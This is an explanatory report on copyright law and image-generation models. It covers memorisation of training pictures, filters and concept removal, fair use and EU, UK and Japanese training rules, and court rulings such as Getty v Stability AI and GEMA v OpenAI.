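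The detection rates are rough. GPT-4o detected protected content in 42.6% of the original model's comic pictures, while LLaVA, a second AI judge, detected it in 90.5%. Both rates fell sharply after the removal. But the experiment didn't test whether FLUX.1 would still reproduce a particular photograph from its training set, which is different from drawing a recognisable superhero.

### Filters, and why they don't bind users of downloaded weights

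Companies can filter the prompts people send to their services. Midjourney banned the word "Afghan" to stop its model from reproducing *Afghan Girl*, a famous copyrighted photograph. According to Chen and colleagues, such bans aren't enough to prevent copying. The ban also blocks requests for pictures of Afghan hounds. Word filters also do little to stop harmless-looking phrases like the T-shirt prompts that Yarkoni and colleagues used.

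Developers can check the generated image for copying instead of guessing from the prompt, but the checking program needs a set of pictures to compare it with. The program can miss copies of pictures outside that set, and images that mix parts of several pictures.

Wei, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Responsible Diffusion*, note that prompt filters and safety checkers leave the model's parameters unchanged. These are separate programs that run before and after the network, so someone who downloads the weights can delete the code that calls them. They can also remove changes to guidance and steering away from training pictures, because both are part of the code that generates the picture.

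Deduplication, timestep sampling, differential privacy and concept removal affect the model's weights, so they affect every downloaded copy. Users can still undo some of this. For example, someone with a few dozen pictures of a removed character can use them to train the model to generate that character again.

If researchers find a memorised picture after release, the developer can publish a corrected model and take down the old one, but this doesn't delete copies on other people's computers or other websites. The original release of Stable Diffusion 2, for example, now requires a login, but Majhi and Bagchi ran their tests on an identical copy that a community account hosts publicly. Models that users have built from an old release can also keep its memorised pictures, as RealisticVision did. These are even harder to correct, because each is a separate file with its own owner.

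## Is it lawful to train an image model on copyrighted pictures without permission?

Whether such training is lawful depends on the country, and no court has ruled on the training of Stable Diffusion 3 or FLUX. In the European Union, commercial developers may probably train on openly accessible pictures unless the owner has validly opted out. In the United Kingdom, they generally need permission. Japan allows most training. In the United States, legality depends on whether training is fair use, and the courts hearing the artists' and photographers' suits against Stability AI have not yet addressed that question.

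Each country's law covers the copying done there. If a developer in Freiburg downloads pictures to servers in Virginia and trains there, a photographer's complaint about the training falls mainly under US law. The picture agency Getty Images dropped the training claim from its UK suit against Stability AI because it could not show that the training took place in Britain. According to a recital (an explanatory statement) of the EU AI Act, developers who offer general-purpose models in the EU should respect EU opt-outs wherever they train. The AI Office enforces this duty, but the duty doesn't by itself give the photographer a claim for damages.

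Most of the decided cases concern text:

| Case | What the defendant copied | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bartz v. Anthropic (US) | Books | Training was fair use, keeping pirated books was not; settled |
| Kadrey v. Meta (US) | Books | Training was fair use on the evidence presented |
| Thomson Reuters v. Ross (US) | Summaries of points of law | Not fair use, upheld on appeal |
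| Andersen v. Stability AI (US) | Artworks | Main hearing in September 2027 |
| Getty Images v. Stability AI (US) | Photographs | Refiled in California in 2025 |
| Evox v. Stability AI (US) | Car photographs | Hearing on dismissal in January 2027 |
| Kneschke v. LAION (Germany) | One photograph | Lawful according to two courts; final appeal pending |
| Like Company v. Google (EU) | News articles | Adviser's opinion delivered, judgment to come |

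### The four fair-use factors

Training on pictures requires copying them, so US developers seldom argue that they copied nothing. They argue fair use, and they have to prove it. Judges weigh four factors together:

1. the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial
2. the nature of the copyrighted work
3. how much of the work the defendant used
4. the effect on the market for the work, or on its value

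To assess the purpose of a use, judges ask whether it is transformative, meaning that it adds something new and serves a different end from the original. A developer's best argument is that nobody looks at the wedding picture during training. The program uses it to adjust the model's weights slightly, so that the model can draw other scenes. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, has twice accepted a similar argument, holding that search engines could copy photographs to show them as thumbnails because the thumbnails helped people find things and did not replace the photographs.

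Copyright owners rely on a 2023 Supreme Court decision about an Andy Warhol print based on Lynn Goldsmith's portrait of the musician Prince. The Warhol Foundation had licensed the print to a magazine, and Goldsmith also earned money by licensing her portrait to magazines. Because both pictures served much the same purpose, the first fair-use factor favoured Goldsmith, even though Warhol had changed the portrait's look. The Copyright Alliance (2026), a rightholders' group, argues in a brief against OpenAI that this decision undermines the earlier rulings that AI companies cite. A generated picture can be used instead of a photograph, unlike a thumbnail, which leads viewers to it. Stability AI also filtered its training pictures for aesthetic quality, so owners can argue that the company wanted the photographers' creative choices and not just facts about brides and churches.

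The second factor usually favours photographers and illustrators, whose work is creative, but it rarely decides a case.

Training on whole pictures counts against developers under the third fair-use factor unless their purpose requires it. The amount that reaches the public also matters. A federal appeals court in New York let Google scan entire books partly because its search engine showed readers only snippets. The pieces of shop photographs that researchers recovered from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and FLUX.1 [schnell] are therefore relevant.

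Under the fourth factor, the clearest harm is a copy that replaces the original. Owners also claim the fees they would have earned from training licences. A market for licensing pictures exists; Databricks, for example, has a licence from Shutterstock. Developers reply that this reasoning is circular, because any copier could have paid a fee, and a fee is owed only if the use was unfair. In 1994 the New York appeals court nevertheless counted lost licence fees against Texaco, whose researchers had photocopied journal articles, because a workable licensing market existed.

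### What the book rulings decided

In June 2025, two federal judges in San Francisco ruled on language models trained on books. Both found the training highly transformative and refused to count lost fees for training licences as harm.

In Bartz v. Anthropic, Judge William Alsup held that Anthropic's training on copyrighted books was fair use, as was scanning printed books it had bought. But Anthropic had also downloaded more than 7 million pirated books and kept them as a permanent library, which Alsup treated as a separate use and found was not fair. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per book, to settle. Because that payment was for pirated books, it is little evidence of what a developer would have to pay for training.

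In Kadrey v. Meta, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta on the narrower ground that the 13 authors suing it had presented no meaningful evidence of market harm. He thought that training without permission would be unlawful in many circumstances, because a model can flood the market with competing works.

Photographers can argue that their cases differ from these rulings on the facts. The plaintiffs in Bartz did not allege that users received infringing copies, and experts in Kadrey could not get more than 50 words of any plaintiff's book out of Meta's model. An image model can reproduce most of a photograph in a single output, as Stable Diffusion 1.4 sometimes did. This argument is stronger for the owners of pictures the model has reproduced than for the owner of a wedding picture posted once, which it has probably never reproduced.

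The piracy part applies less well to image models, because their developers have mostly collected pictures from open websites, where anyone can view them without paying. A court could still count it against a developer if it bypassed technical barriers or bought pictures from someone who had.

### Market dilution

In May 2025, shortly before the two rulings, the US Copyright Office released a pre-publication version of its report on generative AI training. The Office expected training on a large and varied collection to be transformative in many cases, but thought that commercial use of vast numbers of works to make content that competes with them, especially when the works were accessed illegally, went beyond established fair use. It did not declare training lawful or unlawful in general. Courts can consider the Office's view but do not have to follow it.

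The most disputed idea in the Copyright Office's report is market dilution. Suppose a stock photographer sells pictures of people shaking hands in offices. A model trained on those pictures and many others can make a new handshake picture for almost nothing. The photographer can lose a sale to it even if it doesn't resemble any photograph in the training set. The Office argued that this harm belongs under the fourth fair use factor, which refers to the effect of the *use* on the market, but acknowledged that courts had little precedent to go on.

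Defenders of training reply that copyright stops people from copying a work but lets them compete with it. A photographer who learns by studying other people's handshake pictures is free to take their customers. Alsup compared the authors' complaint to objecting that teaching schoolchildren to write well will lead to competing works. Chhabria rejected the comparison because a model lets one person generate countless works in a tiny fraction of the time it would otherwise take.

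The two cases do differ in scale, but that doesn't settle whether the law should count competition from pictures that copy nothing protected. If courts accept the dilution argument, it will be stronger for some kinds of pictures than for others. It fits stock photographs of handshakes, which are largely interchangeable, but it hardly helps a wedding photographer whose income comes from commissions, because couples want pictures of their own wedding.

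Copyright owners would also need better evidence than the plaintiffs offered in Kadrey to show that the unlicensed copying caused the harm. A fall in stock-picture sales after 2022 would not be enough, because the lost customers might have turned to a model trained entirely on licensed pictures.

### Thomson Reuters v. Ross

On September 29, 2026, the Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, ruled against an AI developer in the first US appeals court decision on fair use in AI training, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026).

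Ross Intelligence, a start-up, built a legal search engine. To train it, a contractor wrote about 25,000 memos, many with questions based on headnotes, the short summaries of points of law in Thomson Reuters' Westlaw database. The search engine showed users only passages from court opinions, which are not under copyright, and never the headnotes. The court still found that the copying was not fair use. Montgomery-Reeves (2026) explains in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* that Ross had used the headnotes for "a highly similar purpose" and aspired to compete directly with Westlaw.

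Picture owners can use that reasoning. It shows that a developer can lose a case over the copies made for training, even if no output infringes. The closest match would be a stock agency suing the maker of a generator that companies use instead of stock photographs.

The court also gave developers grounds to distinguish the case. Ross's system "was not a generative AI" and created no new expression. Ross sought the same customers as a single database, while Stable Diffusion 3 makes new pictures for many purposes, most of which do not compete with any one photographer. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that copyright lawyers expect the pending AI suits to test how broadly the court's reasoning applies.

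Some of the criticism of the ruling doesn't apply to pictures. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court misapplied the merger doctrine, which denies copyright to wording when there are only a few ways to express the idea. There may be only a few ways to state a legal rule briefly. But photographers choose the angle, the light and the moment, so a court would seldom doubt that an ordinary photograph is original enough for copyright.

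### The suits over pictures

All three suits over pictures are now in California. Neither the Third Circuit's decision nor the two San Francisco rulings bind the courts there, though judges will read them.

Three artists, including the cartoonist Sarah Andersen, sued Stability AI, Midjourney and the art website DeviantArt in January 2023, more than a year before Stable Diffusion 3 came out. They later added Runway, which had worked on an early Stable Diffusion model. In August 2024 Judge William Orrick let the copyright infringement claims go ahead and dismissed several others, including claims that the companies had removed copyright information. At that stage a judge assumes the allegations are true, so he didn't decide whether the training was lawful.

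PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026) reports that copyright claims remain against all four companies, along with claims against Midjourney under the Lanham Act, the federal trademark law. On September 29, 2027, Orrick will hear requests to let the artists represent a wider class of owners and to decide issues without a trial. There is no trial date. Orrick has extended the schedule twice in 2026 and wrote that he did not expect to do so again.

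Getty sued Stability AI in Delaware in February 2023 over more than 12 million photographs. After a long dispute about whether that court had jurisdiction over a British company, Getty withdrew the suit and filed it again in California in August 2025. The California court does not appear to have ruled on fair use yet. Getty's case for market harm is stronger than most individual photographers' because its business is licensing pictures, including for AI training.

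Evox Productions, which photographs cars, sued in July 2026. Evox says the LAION datasets used to train Stable Diffusion included its photographs, about 104,000 of them according to PayAuthors' *Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt move to dismiss EVOX's car-photo suit* (2026). US law sets damages of at least $750 per infringed work if the owner registered it in time. If the court counted every photograph as a separate, registered work, the minimum would be about $78 million.

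Stability AI has asked the court to dismiss the case, with a hearing planned for January 11, 2027. It argues that training a general-purpose model on the photographs was fair use as a matter of law. That is an ambitious argument at this early stage, since fair use usually depends on facts that neither side has yet proved. The company also argues that Evox is trying to own a photographic "look" of white backgrounds and a certain camera height. This could matter for Evox's claim about outputs, but it is not a defense to the claim that Stability AI copied the photographs to train its model.

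Stability AI's third argument is that Evox sued too late. Copyright owners have three years to sue, and Stability AI says the period began by October 2022, when Stable Diffusion and the LAION datasets were public. Evox sued almost four years after that. If the court agrees, photographers who suspect that Stable Diffusion 3 was trained on their pictures may have to sue during 2027.

Further US rulings on text will probably come before rulings on images. OpenAI has asked a New York court to decide its case without a trial, and the Copyright Alliance filed a brief in response in October 2026. Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer': Fair Use Fight Irks Anthropic Judge* reports that the judge in a California suit over song lyrics called Anthropic's fair-use arguments "slippery" at a hearing.

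### The EU's two mining exceptions

The EU has no general fair-use defence, but its 2019 copyright directive contains two exceptions for text and data mining, where data includes pictures. The directive defines such mining as "any automated analytical technique aimed at analysing text and data in digital form" to generate information such as patterns and correlations.

Article 3 lets research organisations and cultural institutions, such as libraries and museums, mine works for scientific research if they have lawful access to them. Copyright owners cannot opt out. Article 4 lets anyone mine lawfully accessible works for any purpose, including a commercial one, and keep the copies for as long as the mining requires. Owners can opt out of Article 4 by expressly reserving their rights, and for works online they must do so in an appropriate way, such as in machine-readable form. Companies like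 Stability AI and Black Forest Labs would normally have to rely on Article 4.

Rightholders argue that generative training is not mining. They say lawmakers in 2019 had in mind programs that extract information about works, such as how often a word occurs, whereas an image generator absorbs photographers' expression and then competes with them. But the definition of mining is broad, and training does look for patterns across a collection. The AI Act, adopted five years later, also requires developers of general-purpose models to respect opt-outs under Article 4, which would make little sense if Article 4 did not apply to training.

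Open Future's *LAION Round 2* (2025) finds that EU courts had so far consistently treated AI training as text and data mining. However, a Munich court held in GEMA v. OpenAI that the copyright exception for such mining does not cover song lyrics a model has memorised.

### Kneschke v. LAION

The leading European case about a picture concerns a photograph by Robert Kneschke, a German stock photographer. LAION downloaded it from a picture agency's website to check whether the image matched its description. According to Bird & Bird's *Higher Regional Court Hamburg Confirms AI Training was Permitted*, the agency's terms of service, written in ordinary language, prohibited using "automated programs" to download its pictures. Kneschke argued that this was a valid opt-out.

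Kneschke lost his case against LAION in the Regional Court of Hamburg in September 2024. According to Freshfields' *AI training copyright part 2*, the court accepted that LAION had copied the photograph but held that the research exception allowed it. Since owners cannot opt out of that exception, the agency's terms made no difference. The court still discussed them and, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Kneschke vs. LAION*, indicated that the sentence in the terms was machine-readable, as required.

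The Higher Regional Court dismissed Kneschke's appeal on December 10, 2025, but took the opposite view of the opt-out. ECIJA's *Germany* (2026) explains that both the general exception and the research exception covered the download, because a reservation in ordinary language was not enough. The court considered the technology of 2021, when LAION downloaded the picture, and Kneschke had not shown that programs could reliably interpret such a reservation at that time.

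Germany's Federal Court of Justice heard the final appeal on September 3, 2026. It is due to rule on December 17, according to Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026).

In this case, LAION, a non-profit, used the photograph only to compile its dataset, not to train a model. A company that later downloads the photograph for training makes its own copy and needs its own legal basis. The discussion of Article 4 is therefore more useful to commercial developers than LAION's success under the research exception.

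### Like Company v. Google

The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, has not yet ruled in its first generative-AI case. The Hungarian news-site operator Like Company sued Google over its chatbot Gemini. A Budapest court asked the Court of Justice whether training on news articles infringes the publisher's rights or falls under the mining exception.

Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the judges, delivered an opinion on November 3, 2026. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), he advised them not to answer the training questions. Nothing showed that Google had trained on Like Company's articles, and the publisher's special right covers "online use" of a press publication, which does not include training. A photographer would also struggle to prove that a model was trained on their pictures,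 because membership tests, which check whether a work was in the training data, hardly work on large models.

In *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited*, Szpunar (2026) adds for completeness that the mining exception generally allows training on protected works. Exceptions in EU copyright law must also pass a three-step test. They must cover a special case, not conflict with the normal exploitation of the work, and not unreasonably harm the owner's interests. Szpunar finds that the test doesn't change the result, but he warns that some of his views on the hypothetical questions are provisional.

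KIberblick's *EuGH-Gutachten* (2026), a German account of the opinion, describes two conditions. Developers must have lawful access, so they can't take works from obvious pirate sites or bypass technical protection. They must also respect machine-readable opt-outs. Terms of service could count as an opt-out if current crawlers can reliably interpret them. The same wording that didn't protect Kneschke's picture from a download in 2021 might therefore protect a picture downloaded today.

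The case concerns text, but this part of the opinion should apply quite directly to pictures, because Article 4 covers protected works in general. The opinion does not bind the judges, however, and if they follow Szpunar's main advice, they will not answer the training question.

Szpunar points to the training-data summary that the AI Act requires as the way to check whether developers respect opt-outs. FLUX 3's summary is too vague to help photographers do this.

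### Opting out in practice

The usual machine-readable opt-out is robots.txt, a text file listing the pages on a website that crawlers should leave alone. Until recently, site owners had to list each company's crawler by name. On October 30, 2026, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI said they would recognise one shared entry for AI training, which Kevin Kelley of Anthropic had proposed in a draft internet standard. None of the three honoured it yet when *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out* (Sasson, 2026) described the plan. *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* (Cooper, 2026) lists Anthropic as a fourth supporter. Neither account mentions Stability AI or Black Forest Labs.

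Robots.txt suits publishers better than photographers. It applies to a website rather than a picture, so a photographer who posts on someone else's platform depends on whether that platform opts out. As with the opt-out scheme for Stable Diffusion 3, opting out in one place doesn't cover reposts elsewhere.

In *The Battle for Data*, a policy brief financed by Meta, Biga (2026) favours letting owners opt out over requiring developers to get licences. Biga argues that if developers needed a licence for every item, they would face major barriers to data, and countries could lose the chance to develop models that reflect their own culture. Under an opt-out rule, artists would still have copyright protection against infringing outputs. Biga also concedes that no rule can maximise both access for developers and benefits for owners. Artists mainly object that an opt-out rule leaves them to do the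 work of excluding their pictures.

### The United Kingdom

The UK left the EU before it had to adopt the 2019 directive. Section 29A of its Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 lets people with lawful access to a work copy it for computer analysis, but only for non-commercial research. A company that trains a commercial image model in the UK on copyrighted pictures therefore generally needs a licence. Getty's appeal against its High Court defeat by Stability AI, covered in Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*, concerns the finished model and does not change the rule on training.

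In December 2024 the government proposed an exception like Article 4, with an opt-out and more disclosure by developers. Of those who responded through the consultation's online form, 3% supported that option and 88% wanted developers to need a licence in every case. The result made the proposal politically difficult, although respondents were not a random sample and creators had organised a large campaign.

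Parliament then required the government to publish a report on copyright and AI, which it did in March 2026. The government said it no longer had a preferred option and would not change the law until it was confident that a reform would work for both creators and AI companies. The report did not come with a bill. Developers argue that leaving the law unchanged makes artists no better off, because companies can train abroad and offer the model in Britain. Creators reply that a copyright exception would deprive them of licensing income they could earn in a working market.

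### Japan

Japan has the most permissive rule of the four. Since 2019, Article 30-4 of its Copyright Act has allowed anyone to use works for data analysis, including commercially, as long as the purpose is not to enjoy the thoughts or feelings the works express. Owners have no general right to opt out. The exception does not apply if the use would unreasonably harm the owner's interests, for example if a developer copies a database that its owner sells for AI training. In 2024 guidance, the Agency for Cultural Affairs said that it also does not apply if the developer also wants the model to reproduce the creative expression in its training pictures. The exception would probably cover a first training run on a billion varied pictures, but probably not training a downloaded FLUX model on one illustrator's drawings so that it can reproduce their distinctive characters.

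## Is a trained model itself an unlawful copy?

A developer could train a model in Japan, where the law allows most training, and then offer the weights for download in the UK. UK copyright does not cover copying done in Japan. But if the weights are a copy of a photographer's pictures, bringing them into the UK or passing them on there could infringe UK copyright, wherever the training took place. The question matters most to developers who publish weights and businesses that download them.

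On November 4, 2025, the High Court in London held that Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of Getty's photographs, but on November 11 a Munich court held that OpenAI's language models contained copies of song lyrics. Neither case involved Stable Diffusion 3 or FLUX.

### What remained of Getty's case

The London High Court's ruling in *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025) covers much less than Getty originally claimed. Getty had accused Stability AI of copying millions of its pictures for training, but by the end of the trial it accepted that there was no evidence of any training in the UK and dropped the claim. The models had been trained on rented Amazon computers, which Stability AI said were abroad. Getty also dropped its claim about outputs, because Stability AI had blocked the prompts that produced the examples in evidence.

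In a second ruling that December, *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025), Mrs Justice Joanna Smith of the High Court dismissed the abandoned claims. She required the order to state that Getty had abandoned them, so that nobody could later suggest she had decided them.

The remaining copyright claim was for secondary infringement, which means importing or dealing in an infringing copy that someone else made. It concerned Stable Diffusion 1.1 to 1.4, 1.6, 2.0, 2.1 and the XL series, all older than Stable Diffusion 3. Stability AI did not contest that 17 sample works were in the training data of version 1.4 and later versions.

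UK law forbids people to import "an article" that they know, or have reason to believe, is an infringing copy, unless it is for private and domestic use. It also forbids them to possess or distribute such an article in the course of business. Under section 27(3) of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act, an imported article is an infringing copy if "its making in the United Kingdom would have constituted an infringement". A hobbyist who downloads a model for private use at home would not be liable for importing it, but a design studio might be.

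### Why a download can be an "article"

Smith rejected Stability AI's arguments that an article has to be a physical object and that nobody can import or possess pure information. The same Act defines copying to include "storing the work in any medium by electronic means". In 1988 that meant floppy disks and magnetic tape, but courts normally apply a statute to later technology too, so she held that the definition also covers cloud storage. If only physical objects counted as articles, authors would lose protection whenever people copied and traded their works electronically.

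Smith also considered whether the models had been imported into the UK, in case a higher court rejected her main conclusion. She found that downloading a model in the UK counts as importing it, and that people there had downloaded versions 2.x and XL many times, perhaps millions. Using DreamStudio, Stability AI's online service, does not count as importing the model, because the weights stay on servers abroad. By the same reasoning, a British company that downloads FLUX.2 [dev] imports its weights, while a customer of the FLUX.2 [pro] service does not, provided the servers are outside the UK. A ruling that weights are infringing copies would therefore hurt developers who publish their models more than those who keep them private.

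Stability AI would also have had trouble claiming ignorance, because Smith found that it knew, or had reason to believe, that the training pictures had been collected without the owners' consent. In an internal email of February 2023, an employee called every model then in development "not releasable" because of problems that included copyright.

### Why the weights were not an "infringing copy"

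Getty argued that nobody could have made this model without its photographs, which an article on Mondaq calls a "but for" argument. Relying on the words "its making", Getty said that if making the model in Britain would have involved unlawful copying, the model is an infringing copy whatever it contains. Getty did not claim that the weights contained its photographs.

Both sides cited Sony v Ball, a 2004 case about a memory chip that held copied data for a fraction of a second. The judge had written that "retention as a copy is no part of the definition". Getty took this to mean that a model need not hold a copy. Smith pointed out that the chip had held one, and was an infringing copy only during that time. She concluded that an article must have contained a copy at some point to be an infringing copy. In her view, the weights had never contained one because they were "purely the product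 of the patterns and features which they have learnt".

Her reading gives the word "copy" its ordinary meaning and avoids some odd results. Suppose an author illegally photocopies a hundred articles while researching a textbook but uses none of their wording. If any copying during its production made the textbook an infringing copy, importing it could infringe the copyright in all hundred articles. Getty can reply that training differs from research because every picture directly adjusts the weights.

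Smith's answer to Getty's policy argument is less convincing. Getty's counsel warned that companies could copy works abroad and then bring the results to Britain. Smith replied that Parliament could not have meant to cover a model that is not an infringing copy. But Getty had cited the law's purpose to help decide what "infringing copy" means, so this reply is circular.

The technical evidence was also narrower than the result might suggest. Professor Brox, an expert witness, compared the 220 terabytes of LAION-5B with the 3.44-gigabyte file for versions 1.1 to 1.4, which is about 64,000 times smaller. This difference proves that the file can't hold all the pictures, but it could easily hold a few, since a 100-kilobyte photograph would take up only 0.003% of the file.

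The experts on both sides agreed that Stable Diffusion can produce nearly identical copies of training pictures, and that some of a network's weights can encode individual pictures while most encode general patterns. Smith found no evidence that this had happened with any of Getty's works. Carlini and colleagues, however, recovered about a hundred training pictures from version 1.4. The owner of one of those pictures could argue that the model contains a copy of it, which Getty did not argue about its own works.

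### The appeal

Smith gave Getty permission to appeal on December 16, 2025. She called the issue a "pure question of law" that no court had considered before and on which reasonable lawyers could differ. The Court of Appeal took up the case in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons. It does not appear to have ruled by early December.

The main dispute is still whether an "infringing copy" under section 27 must itself be a copy. Getty argues that the section depends on how the article was made, while Stability AI argues that it depends on what the article is or once contained. At trial, Stability AI called Getty's reading "exorbitant" because it would apply UK law to a model that was trained in the United States and holds none of the works. The music industry intervened over offshore training, which affects songwriters in the same way as photographers.

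Lawyers disagree about what the appeal can cover. Mills & Reeve, a law firm, expects it also to consider whether Smith was right that Stable Diffusion contained no copies of Getty's works. Popple and Acton (2026) say the appeal will not address whether the model stores the works it was trained on. Their view fits the trial better, since Getty accepted there that the model stored none of them. Even a clear win for Stability AI would therefore not settle what happens when a copyright owner proves that a model has memorised their work.

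Lewis Silkin's *A mark of progress* (2025) suggests that a different ruling could have made every generative model trained on unlicensed works infringing when someone downloads it in the UK. Getty is asking for a ruling of roughly that scope, but claimants would still have to prove that they own the works, that the training would have infringed if done in Britain, and that the defendant had reason to know the model was infringing. Such a ruling would not affect services run from abroad.

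Carpmaels & Ransford's *Getty v Stability AI* supports Getty's side by noting that Stable Diffusion could not work as it does without being trained on Getty's works, among many others. This argument is more persuasive for Getty's millions of pictures than for one wedding photograph, without which the model would be almost the same. But Getty's reading of the statute doesn't depend on how much each picture contributed, so if the Court of Appeal accepts that reading, the wedding photographer could rely on it too.

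### The Munich rulings

GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for songwriters, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. OpenAI's models returned the lyrics largely intact in response to simple prompts. OpenAI argued that its models don't store particular texts, only what they have learned from the training data as a whole.

The Munich Regional Court rejected this argument. The lyrics were in the training data, and the outputs matched them too closely, and for too long, to be a coincidence. The court concluded that the weights contained the lyrics in a form that could be turned back into text. EU law gives authors control over reproduction "by any means and in any form", so it did not matter that the lyrics existed only as probabilities spread over many weights, or that people needed a computer to read them. Mills & Reeve point out that the decision does not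 bind UK courts.

In 2026 the same court ruled against the music generator Suno in a case about six sample songs. According to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026), the court found that memorising the songs in the model was a reproduction in Germany, separate from the copying for training in the United States. The court compared the model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which discards some detail but still holds the picture or the song. The comparison works for a song that the model can output, but it works badly for the rest of the training data, because a JPEG file always gives back its picture, while an image model never outputs most of its training pictures.

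The Suno and Getty rulings involved different facts and different legal questions, so The Freelance, a journalists' union magazine, overstates the conflict in considering Suno a direct contradiction of Getty. GEMA proved that the models returned its members' works, while Getty accepted that the weights contained none of its own. The Munich court asked whether a model reproduces a work it has memorised, and Smith asked whether a model that holds no copy can still be an infringing copy because of how it was made. A court could consistently answer yes to the first question and no to the second.

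The British and Munich rulings are still in some tension. Smith described the weights as nothing more than learned patterns, and OpenAI said much the same in its defence in Munich. If a copyright owner showed a British court that a model returns a particular photograph, the judge would have to decide whether patterns that reliably produce the photograph amount to storing it, which Smith did not have to decide.

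American authorities have not ruled out the Munich view. The US Copyright Office wrote in its 2025 report that weights may be copies of works the model has memorised. In Andersen v. Stability AI, the artists may still try to prove that Stable Diffusion contains their works.

### One picture in a hundred million

If Stable Diffusion 3 Medium could reproduce one in every hundred million of its training pictures, and nothing specific from the others, it could reproduce about ten, since it was trained on about a billion. At two bytes per weight, its main network has only about four bytes for each training picture, but that average doesn't rule out the network storing enough to reproduce ten of them.

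Under the Munich court's approach, the model is a copy of only those ten pictures, so their owners have a claim and the wedding photographer probably doesn't. Under Getty's reading, the owners of all billion pictures could have a claim, even if the model memorised nothing.

The better objection to treating this model as a copy is that an order to stop distributing it would also deprive users of everything else it can do, because a developer can't easily remove the ten pictures. That is a reason for a court to consider damages or a corrected version, but it doesn't show that the pictures are absent from the weights.

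### A file that needs a key

An encrypted photograph looks like random numbers until someone enters the key. The file is still a copy, because the key is short and contains nothing of the photograph. Nobody can point to the picture in the encrypted file, so developers cannot show that a model contains no copy just by objecting that nobody can point to a picture in its weights.

The input used to extract a picture from a model can itself contain the picture. Suppose someone subtracts a photograph's pixel values from a list of random numbers and stores the result as a second list. Anyone with both lists can recover the photograph, but each list is useless on its own. Extracting a picture from a model therefore proves little about whether the model contains a copy until we know how much of the picture the user supplied.

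The user of an image model supplies a prompt and the starting noise. A 40-token prompt, with each token drawn from about 50,000 possibilities, can carry at most about 80 bytes of information. That is enough for "bride and groom outside the town hall" but not for the exact folds of a dress. If a short prompt produces the same folds with almost any starting noise, that detail must have come from the weights.

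A program can run a rectified-flow model in reverse to turn the latent of any photograph into noise. Starting again from that noise, the model will return something close to the photograph, even one taken after training ended. The noise has as many numbers as the latent, so it can carry the information needed to rebuild the photograph. A claimant who produces a copy this way has therefore not shown that the model contains one.

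### A picture that appears only when the prompt quotes its caption

Developers can argue that someone who types a training caption word for word has forced the copy out of the model. This may matter when a court decides who is responsible for the output, or how much harm it caused. It is a weak argument about what the weights contain, because the caption only identifies the image and doesn't supply its visual content. The weights can contain a copy even if only the exact caption retrieves it.

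A caption for a simple picture can contain nearly everything needed to draw it. Given "a black square on a white background", the model could produce a close match without having seen the original. Copyright might not protect such a simple picture anyway. With the wedding photograph, the claimant would have to show a match in details that the caption leaves out and that other wedding pictures don't share.

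Stability AI blocked the prompts in Getty's evidence. Blocking a caption in this way doesn't change the model's weights, so it wouldn't help a developer whose published model already counts as a copy.

### What technical evidence would count

The evidence a copyright owner needs depends on which legal test the court adopts. Under Getty's reading, the owner only has to prove that the developer trained the model on the picture. Under the Munich approach, the owner must also show that the weights retain the picture.

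| Evidence | Was the picture used in training? | Do the weights contain it? |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's files include the picture | Strong evidence | Almost none |
| A positive membership test on a large model | Weak | Very weak |
| Close copies from a short prompt, with many random noises | Strong | Strong |
| A close copy from noise calculated from the picture | None | None |
| No copies after a long search | Almost none | Some evidence against |

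The best experiment would compare two models that differ only in whether the claimant's picture was in the training set. If only the model trained on the picture reproduces its details, the match is unlikely to be a coincidence. Training a second Stable Diffusion 3 for one lawsuit would cost far too much, so claimants would have to use similar pictures from outside the training set as controls. They would also have to test the exact version of the model the defendant distributed.

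A partial copy can be enough, because UK law protects any substantial part of a work. Courts judge whether a part is substantial by its importance as well as its size. Researchers have recognised shop photographs in outputs of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and FLUX.1 [schnell], so the owners of those photographs have the best technical starting point for a claim against these two model families. They would still need proper experimental controls, and a plain room or an ordinary pose may involve too little creative choice to be protected.

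### Does rectified flow change the legal analysis?

A trained model is probably not itself an unlawful copy. None of these laws depends on how a network was trained, and developers copy the pictures for rectified flow just as they do for older diffusion methods.

The velocity a rectified-flow model learns to predict includes the training picture, while the older models in Getty's case learned to predict only the noise. If a claimant relied on this difference to argue that the model is a copy, the argument would apply equally to the older models, because either prediction can be calculated from the other.

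In small experiments by Sule and colleagues, flow-matching models usually copied more than ordinary diffusion models. If large rectified-flow models did the same, more owners could prove that the weights contain their work, but the legal test would stay the same.

Distillation may matter more, because a developer that trained a second model only on pictures made by the first could argue that it copied no photographs in making the second. That might be a good defence under Getty's reading, which depends on how the model was made, but a poor one in Munich if the second model had inherited a memorised picture from the first. Black Forest Labs has not disclosed which pictures it used to distil FLUX.1 [dev], so outsiders can't tell whether it could make this argument.

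## Who is responsible when an output resembles a protected work?

The user who asked for the picture, the company that ran the model and the company that trained it can each be responsible. In the United States, copyright owners have their strongest case against users who publish infringing pictures and their weakest against a developer that only publishes the model's weights. No court appears to have decided the question for Stable Diffusion 3 or FLUX.

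### What the output resembles

An output that closely matches the wedding photograph is the simplest case, because copyright protects the photographer's framing, lighting and choice of moment. The photographer still has to show copying, since two people can lawfully take similar pictures independently. US law doesn't require that the user meant to copy, although innocence can reduce the damages. Someone who publishes an image generated from the prompt "Abstract Art Unisex T-Shirt" could therefore infringe a shop photograph they have never seen.

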